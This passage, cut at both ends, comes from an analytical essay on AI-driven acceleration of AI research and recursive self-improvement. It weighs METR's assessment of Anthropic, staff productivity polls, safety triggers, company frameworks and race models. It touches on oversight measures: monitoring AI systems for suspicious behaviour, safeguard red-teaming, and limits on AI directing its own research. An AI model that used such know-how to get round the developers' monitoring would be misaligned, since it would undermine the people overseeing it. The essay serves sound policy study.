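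So a distant finish makes agreement easier, even if nobody knows how distant it is. But under the uniform prior, the rising hazard would eventually pass any such limit. Racers who foresaw this might break the agreement earlier, since cooperation that will soon end gives them little incentive to comply. Abraham and colleagues leave the case where the chance of AGI changes over time to future work.

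Waiting for science to locate the threshold is risky. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that early signals of a tipping point can be wrong, and that even correct ones may come too late. They recommend penalties that don't depend on the threshold. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, for example, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so each country wanted to join as long as the others did.

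An AI agreement might similarly cut off a violator's supply of chips. In the starting case, cheating is worth 6 more than keeping the agreement, so a penalty above 6 would deter cheating if it were certain. The penalty would have to be larger if the race were more decisive or the prize were larger, and it would have to take effect before the violator was far enough ahead to be immune to it.

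## What measurements of AI research automation show

To enforce an agreement, the parties need to know how fast each developer is progressing and how much of that speed comes from AI. Developers and outside evaluators test what AI can do, measure how much work it does inside companies, ask staff how much it helps, and track how quickly new models improve. Outsiders can check the tests most easily, but the tests are the furthest removed from actual research.

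### Tests of what AI can do

METR's 50 percent *time horizon* measures an AI's ability by how long people need for the software tasks it has a 50 percent chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take people an hour, though the model itself may take more or less time.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't always reflect equal gains in AI ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AI improved at a steady pace, its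 horizon would grow quickly through the easy range and then more slowly, and a forecaster might wrongly conclude that progress was stalling. Steady growth in the horizon through both ranges would hide an acceleration in AI's ability.

Anthropic runs a test that is closer to AI research, in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic reported these results itself, and they are unaudited. Its engineers had presumably already optimised the code they use in practice, so the results don't mean that Anthropic's training became 52 times cheaper.

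A program can score that test by measuring time. Naam argues that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they favour tasks with clear right and wrong answers, while real work is messier. He also finds that the gap between benchmark performance and performance on real work is growing. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. But his evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not released comparable data, so it does not directly contradict the findings about Anthropic below.

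The experiment with unpublished papers, which Salvaggio cites, avoids some of these problems because the agents could not have read the answers beforehand and had to carry out research projects. It also exposed weaknesses that short, well-defined tasks would miss. But measuring this way is slow because each attempt is a whole project.

Tests also stop showing improvement once models score close to the maximum. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate" in this way, as Benzinga (2026) reported. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and also conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

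### Records of what AI does inside companies

Company records describe real work but often measure the wrong thing. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merges into its shared codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

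Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless infers that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him. A simple calculation shows how much such assumptions matter. Suppose coding contributes one third of research output and researchers do no more of their other work than before. On a standard economic assumption, eight times as much code then doubles output (the cube root of 8 is 2). Output rises by a factor of 1.5 if coding contributes only a fifth, and by 1.6 if it contributes a third but half of the new lines are padding.

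Anthropic has also tried to measure research instead of lines of code. In a September 2026 post, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that this research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Six months of growth is thin evidence for that forecast, especially since Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

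The share of research work that AI does is also different from how much it speeds up progress. If AI did 26 percent of all research tasks at almost no cost, Jones's equations imply that progress would be only 1.35 or 1.8 times as fast, depending on the bottlenecks. These figures are rough guides at best, because Claude also helps with projects that people lead, and the projects it leads still require money and supervision.

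### Asking the staff

Surveys are cheap and can cover kinds of work that no test includes. But METR (2026) notes that public surveys have tended to show larger productivity gains than field experiments, and that no one knows exactly how overstated the survey results are. METR still wants AI companies to run good surveys, since benchmarks, experiments and usage data also miss things.

In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

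Engineers who report a productivity gain may mean something weaker than readers assume. Anthropic's engineers said that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Read strictly, this means that AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research spells out this reading and considers a gain that large very unlikely. But an engineer could honestly report a fourfold gain because she ran four analyses in a day instead of one. The value of her work would have risen less than fourfold, since without AI she would have run only the most useful of the four.

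By October 2026, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

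Even if researchers really were 12 times as productive, progress would not be 12 times as fast. One estimate mentioned earlier puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training models. If researchers contribute a third of research effort and computing power the rest, a twelvefold gain in their productivity raises total effort by a factor of 2.3. If the polls exaggerate and the real gain is sixfold, the factor is 1.8, and if it is fourfold, 1.6. So if staff overstate their own gain by a factor of three, the estimate of total effort is too high by a factor of only about 1.4.

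### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough measurement so far of how fast the models themselves improve. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with access to the company's internal data. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, code statistics, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. They also conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld from METR a few items that it considered too sensitive, and redacted other evidence from the published version.

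METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the METR staff on the project hold this view, though they disagree among themselves and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. They had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder as it advances and depends on computing power, so something else would have to grow very fast to double the pace.

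The central estimate is an acceleration factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which compares the pace of progress since October 2025 with the pace before. The calculation starts from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method also used for school exams, to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from the pattern of scores. This places models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of explanatory notes, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, and most of the benchmarks are internal.

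To detect an acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user's reworking of METR's graph, gives a recent slope of about 29 points a year. The ratio of the two slopes is 1.9, so the earlier slope was about 15 points a year. Anthropic therefore gained roughly as much in one year as it had in the previous two.

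METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it, though this figure is very uncertain. If progress runs at 1.9 times its earlier rate, newer use of AI would then account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without it progress would run at 1.18 times the earlier rate. Newer use of AI therefore makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The full effect of AI could be larger, since researchers were already getting some help from it in the earlier period.

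Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds them up mainly as an assistant and makes few contributions entirely by itself, although METR saw signs that this may soon change. METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute and data, and found none that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, so it is not confident that it has found them all.

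### Other explanations for the doubling

The confidence interval accounts for the scatter of the scores around the two lines, but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing or that something other than AI assistance made the line steeper.

METR lists several reasons why it could be overstating the acceleration. The index concentrates on tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that earlier progress may also have been faster than it looks, which would make the acceleration look too large. If the true earlier rate was 20 points a year, for example, a recent rate of 29 would be only 1.45 times as fast.

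METR's estimate could also be too low. Some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, and a single straight line fitted to the data since October 2025 averages over such changes. The index has also at times grown more slowly than real-world impact.

The forum post *nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes a different cause. The industry's best scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The rise in Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. AI assistance can't explain OpenAI's faster gains, because coding agents were still too weak in 2024.

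The alternative explanation, that Anthropic has merely caught up with a better training method, is a serious one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four measures of capability. METR believes that causes other than AI probably played a large role in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. METR's claim concerns the speed in October 2026, and outsiders can't examine much of the evidence for it. If the alternative is right, Anthropic's progress should continue along the new, steeper line. If AI assistance is the main cause, the line should keep getting steeper as the assistants improve.

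A one-time jump could also look like an acceleration. Suppose a developer usually gains 15 points a year, and then one unusually good model adds an extra 10. The developer gains 25 points that year, 1.7 times the usual amount, but only 15 the next. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. In its analysis, METR also rejects a jump with no change in slope. But dprkay finds that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well, which would mean a smaller lasting acceleration than 1.9.

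Finally, a ratio of slopes assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Fithian's analysis of time horizons shows that such an assumption can easily fail. If the newest benchmarks spread strong models further apart than the old ones did, steady progress would look like acceleration.

### Anthropic's own figures

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the gain in research speed from AI as large but still less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

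METR compared both versions in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. "Not yet 2" and "about 2" can both honestly describe 1.97, but a rival or regulator who read the first would have formed a different impression from one who read the second.

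Anthropic's later figures are closer to METR's. The technical document for Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, some of which had finished training only in September or October. A developer's public models can therefore be months behind the ones it uses for research, so anyone who measures only public models will notice an acceleration late.

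Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

### Why speed does not reveal distance

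Even if METR is right and Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, no one could infer from this how close the company is to the self-improvement threshold. Progress sustains its own acceleration only if r × s is greater than 1, where r is the returns to research and s is how strongly research effort responds to better software. Two developers can progress at the same speed even if r × s is above 1 for one and below 1 for the other.

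To see why, let n be the rate at which research effort would grow from extra staff and chips alone, and let g be the growth rate of software efficiency. Better software adds s × g to the growth of research effort, for a total of n + s × g. Once growth is steady, efficiency grows r times as fast as effort, so g = r × (n + s × g). Solving for g gives

g = r × n ÷ (1 − r × s)

Without help from AI, s is zero and efficiency grows at r × n. If r × s is less than 1, AI therefore eventually multiplies the speed of progress by 1 ÷ (1 − r × s). Progress settles at twice its old speed if r × s is 0.5, and at five times its old speed if it is 0.8. If r × s is 1 or more, progress never settles at a constant speed.

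The table follows three developers, each now progressing twice as fast as it would without AI. Extra staff and chips alone would triple each developer's research effort every year, and r × s stays fixed.

| r × s | Speed now | After 3 months | After 6 months | After a year | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 30 | no limit |

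A single reading of 2 can't distinguish the three developers. Another reading three months later wouldn't help much at METR's level of precision, because all three results would be within or at the edge of the 1.3 to 3 range that METR considers unsurprising now. After a year the difference would be obvious, but by then the third developer would be moving 30 times as fast as it would without AI, and in the model its progress becomes infinite less than two months later.

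Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r × s is a little under 0.6, which implies a long-run speed nearly 2.5 times the old one. A doubling is thus about what we would expect from a developer that is well short of the threshold and may never reach it. But a developer past the threshold would also reach double the old speed as it accelerates.

Both r and s can change. A developer that had settled at twice its old speed could start accelerating again if AI took over a kind of work that used to need people, since this would raise s. It could also slow down if the easy discoveries ran out and r fell. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Relying on that extrapolation means assuming that neither change will interrupt the trend.

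METR's search for bottlenecks is therefore more relevant than its figure of 1.9 to how close runaway self-improvement is, because a bottleneck would lower r or s. But the result of that search is one of the findings METR is least sure of. Even if no bottlenecks are visible over the next 12 months, r × s could still be 0.8, in which case self-improvement would level off without any new obstacle.

To estimate how close it is to runaway self-improvement, a developer would have to measure r and s separately. For s, it could compare two generations of its AI and ask how much more research each makes possible with the same staff and chips. If a model that is twice as efficient raises research effort by 40 percent, s is about 0.49, since 2 to the power of 0.49 is 1.4. For r, it would need a long record of how much effort each past gain in efficiency took. With s at 0.49, r × s is about 0.6 if r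 is 1.25 and about 1.2 if r is 2.5. Eth and Davidson's likely range for r includes both values. METR had access to much of the relevant information, including headcounts, computing power and past gains in algorithmic efficiency, but readers of the public version can't repeat the calculation.

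## When a reading should trigger caution

A developer that finds its progress has doubled in speed can't tell from this how close it is to the self-improvement threshold, but it still has to decide whether to change course. It can make part of that decision in advance by setting a *trigger*, a measured level at which it has said it will add safeguards, slow down or stop. If the trigger is too low, the developer will sometimes slow down unnecessarily and lose ground to its rivals, but setting it higher increases the risk of acting too late.

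### The price of each mistake

Suppose a developer's true acceleration factor, defined here as how many times faster it progresses than it would without AI, is either 1.5, which is harmless, or 3, which is dangerous. The developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is 3. Its measurements scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.5. Slowing down needlessly does 1 unit of harm, and failing to slow down at the dangerous speed does 20.

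| Trigger | Chance of a false alarm at the harmless speed | Chance of a missed alarm at the dangerous speed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 31% | 0.6% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.22 |
| 2.25 | 7% | 7% | 0.32 |
| 2.5 | 2.3% | 16% | 0.65 |

The best of these triggers is 2, even though it produces far more false alarms than missed alarms. So a false alarm does not show that a developer set its trigger too low. If the loss from a false alarm were 5, because rivals would overtake the developer in the meantime, the best trigger would rise to 2.25. If the loss from a missed alarm were 100, the best trigger would fall to 1.7.

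Noisier measurements make the choice much worse. If the standard deviation doubled to 1 and the losses stayed the same, the best trigger would be about 1.2, which is below even the harmless speed. The developer would then slow down in 63 percent of the cases where continuing was safe, and its average loss would triple. Kinniment and colleagues find that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so developers may have to accept more false alarms.

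How far a false alarm sets a developer back depends on how close its rivals are. Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, chief executive Dario Amodei considers this a substantial delay because leading US developers are often only a few months apart. Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead over a US rival, but at most a quarter of the lead over China.

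A needless delay also harms the public. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, list new cures and abundant robotic labour among the benefits that slower progress could put off. In *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee worries that fear of runaway self-improvement will lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, even though the practice is long-standing.

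Some of what a developer does during a false alarm is useful even if runaway self-improvement turns out to be decades away. For example, Anthropic moved staff to security work during its delay and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Different responses should therefore have different triggers. If responding needlessly does harm F and failing to respond to a real danger does harm M, the developer should respond once the chance of danger is above F ÷ (F + M). With M at 20, a delay (F = 1) is worthwhile above about a 5 percent chance of danger, extra monitoring (F = 0.1) above about 0.5 percent, and a long halt (F = 10) only above about 33 percent. Fist and Khan similarly recommend that the US government start now with policies that would do little harm if the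 risks proved overblown.

### How much time a reading leaves

A trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, assumes as his median that the extra speed AI adds to progress doubles every five months. This extra speed is the acceleration factor minus one, so it is 1 when progress runs at 2 times its unaided speed and 9 at 10 times. At that rate, going from 1 to 9 takes 3.17 doublings, or about 16 months.

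METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. The table shows how much of the available time an assessment of that length would use if it began at a factor of 2.

| Doubling time of the extra speed | Time from 2 times to 10 times | Share used by the assessment | Factor when the assessment ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9.5 months | 27% | 2.8 |
| 5 months | 16 months | 16% | 2.4 |
| 10 months | 32 months | 8% | 2.2 |

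With a five-month doubling time, the developer would make about five and a half months of ordinary progress during those 11 weeks, so the assessors' description of the company would be out of date by the time they finished.

Suppose a developer wants new safeguards in place before the factor reaches 10, and needs six months after the assessment to build them. If the extra speed doubles every five months, the assessment must start by the time the factor is 3.8. With a three-month doubling time, it must start by 2.3, and with a ten-month doubling time, it can start as late as 6.

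The developer needs a *safety margin* on top of this because the reading may be too low. METR said it would not be surprised if its estimate of about 2 were really 3, which would mean twice as much extra speed. If the reading is off by that much, the developer is a full doubling time further along than it thinks. To guard against this, it should act on a reading of 1.6 if the doubling time is three months, 2.4 if it is five, and 3.5 if it is ten. A trigger at 2 is therefore early enough if the doubling time is five or ten months, but too late if it is three.

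Nobody knows whether 10 times is the right level to prepare for. If the safeguards had to be ready by 5 times instead, the developer would have to act on a reading of 1.6 even with the five-month doubling time. Building the safeguards in advance could shorten a developer's response time even if it can't take measurements any faster.

Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, makes a similar argument for acting early. In Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he says developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it matters most. On this view, today's reading matters less than whether developers would be able to slow down then.

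### What the companies have promised

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the company to make two years of ordinary progress in one. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and progress must seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

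The first route used to have a lower threshold. In 2025, Anthropic planned new security protections for a model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

Anthropic does not have to stop when it meets the threshold, but its policy calls for it to record critical development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models are aligned with human values, and risk reports with outside review. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic planned to have serious security and monitoring measures in place by the time it reached this point. If so, it needs to finish building them before it meets the threshold.

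Anthropic finished a related task ahead of its target date of 1 January 2027. By 6 October 2026 it had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The goal was for the system to match or beat everything that participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme could find together.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a high standard of security but doesn't have to pause. A model reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep doing so for several months.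 OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Under Kokotajlo's assumption, a developer would take ten months to go from 2 times to 5 times its unaided pace. If OpenAI then spent three months confirming that the speed would last, it would be moving at 7 times its unaided pace before it had to stop. Requiring sustained speed reduces false alarms but uses up the most valuable months.

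The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches the first if it has substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. It reaches the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Reaching either level does not automatically halt training, but the framework recommends stronger protection against theft at each level, and the company reviews the safety case for such a model before releasing it.

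The three companies use different baselines, so the same reading could set off one trigger and not another.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had not yet reached the doubling. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had reached the doubling by then. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking it had not. In a post Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from METR's later assessment and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic seemed to have reached it.

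Anthropic changed its position in 15 days. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said in a further filing that it had determined it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

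A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. In the filing, Anthropic therefore claims to have met the threshold based on what it expects. It is still assessing the data and working out the implications.

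The dispute is partly about what would have happened without AI. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 had other causes, although it believed AI had become a key reason the faster pace continued. The more better training methods contributed to the speed-up, the faster Anthropic has to go before AI has doubled its pace.

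The policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it expects as well as one it observes, which makes a large difference to the timing. If the extra speed doubles every five months, then when the current rate reaches twice the unaided rate, progress over the past year will have averaged only 1.5 times that rate. The yearly average reaches 2 about five months later, when the current rate is already 3. Waiting for a full year of doubled progress would therefore defeat much of the purpose of a trigger at 2.

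However, outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. The evidence it redacted from METR's assessment included forecasts for future models.

### Why a trigger may not bind

A company can also reach its trigger and continue development. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Under its new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its rivals. It argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The policy also includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

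Critics had objected to an earlier change of this kind. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the next level of its safety rules by the time a model reached the level below. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Claude Opus 4 at the lower level without fully keeping that promise. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise and that its current policy included capability thresholds for the next level. Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can back away from it without public scrutiny.

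Anthropic's reason is good if its rivals would continue regardless, as in Tan's model. But the exception applies when the race is close, which is also when developers have the strongest reason to cut safety. If two developers were level and each would pause only with a significant lead, neither would ever pause. In the stopping model, by contrast, either firm can end the race at the ceiling by stopping, because it knows the other will then stop too.

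OpenAI's framework contains a similar exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

The companies doubt that voluntary triggers will be enough. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that frameworks such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's may need to become widely mandated safety standards (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block a release, or even internal training, if the risk is unacceptable. If a rule bound every developer, none could make the excuse that its rivals were not bound, at least within one country.

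### Safeguards that do not wait for a reading

Applying some restrictions at every speed also provides a safety margin. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

Suppose each generation normally takes three months to produce the next, and the extra speed grows by the same proportion each time. Going from 2 times to 10 times the speed would then take 16 months. A 14-day wait in each generation would stretch that to about 18 months, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch it to between 26 and 31. The true effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

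A developer could also decide when to add safeguards based on how it organises research, regardless of the research's speed. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. For example, a rule might allow AI to write code and run experiments but require extra safeguards before AI could choose the experiments and approve changes to its successor.

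Such a line would have a practical advantage over a speed limit, since a company knows when it gives an AI system new authority without waiting for a year of benchmark scores. But research could accelerate without crossing the line while people are still in charge. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, and *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda. A rule about who controls the research might therefore not have applied to Anthropic even as its pace doubled.

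Developers would also have to agree on which arrangements count. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should look like. Outsiders would struggle to enforce any such line at present because the leading developers, as Sarma and colleagues note, do not systematically report how much of their research is done by AI or how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments.

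## Whether knowing one's position makes a race safer

Reports on how much AI speeds up a developer's research would help regulators, but rivals would read them too. A developer that learns it is almost level with its rival may cut safety to get ahead, while one that learns it is far behind may decide that cutting safety is pointless. Whether disclosure makes a race safer depends on which reaction has the larger effect on safety.

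### Three states of knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each racer has a capability, drawn at random between zero and an upper limit µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. For example, a racer with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3 and loses to a racer with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4. The winner's AI then has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

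A racer gets 1 if it succeeds safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if its rival succeeds safely. Here e is the racer's *enmity*, or how much it loses when its rival succeeds instead of it. At an enmity of 1, a racer considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that two racers know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Both choose the same safety level s, and each has an even chance of winning. If one cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting the rival win. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now less safe by ε. The gain and loss balance when s = µ ÷ (2e), so both choose that level, or full safety if the result is above 1.

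When each racer knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's, the more capable racer still wins, so a racer's chance of winning is x/µ. A weak racer loses little by cutting safety, because it would rarely have won anyway. Racers choose a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest racers take the largest risks.

If both capabilities are public, all that matters is the gap between them, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower holds back as long as winning is worth no more than losing, which means

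s ≤ Δ ÷ e

This is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. With an enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4. To catch up, the follower would have to lower its own safety to 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2, the same as it gets from letting the leader win. A gap of 0.05 allows a safety level of only 0.1, which leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster. If the gap is 0.5 or more, the leader can be completely safe. The follower never wins, but the leader has to limit its safety because the follower could overtake it.

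### Why information can raise the danger

The table shows the chance of disaster with two racers, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Enmity | Upper limit of capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
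| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A race is always safest when no racer knows anything, which is why Armstrong and colleagues describe a "curse of too much information". Private and public information are closer in safety. Public information is safer in the first row, where enmity is moderate and cutting safety can easily make up for low capability, but it is more dangerous when capabilities vary widely.

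This is because the danger comes from a weak winner when information is private, and from two racers being close together when it is public. A weak racer wins only if its rival is weak too. If µ doubles, two racers are roughly half as likely to be close, but only a quarter as likely to both be weak.

A developer could not safely aim for the no-information case, though. In the model, a racer can choose its level of safety without knowing anything about its own AI, but a real developer that did not measure its systems would not know which safeguards they needed.

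In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the no-information case. Organisations knew their own resources and knowledge, but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work, so they were effectively ignorant of their own capability. If so, learning how hard AI is would move racers from the first case to the second and raise the danger. But such a discovery would apply to every racer. If it raised or lowered all their capabilities equally, the gaps between them would stay the same, and so would the safety levels in the public case.

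### Adding luck

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the model but let luck affect the result. If k is a racer's capability minus its safety, racer i beats racer j with probability

e^(m × kᵢ) ÷ (e^(m × kᵢ) + e^(m × kⱼ))

where the e being raised to a power is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. This is the same curve as in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, with m in place of 1/σ. A lead of 0.2 in k wins 73 percent of the time if m is 5, and 98 percent of the time if m is 20.

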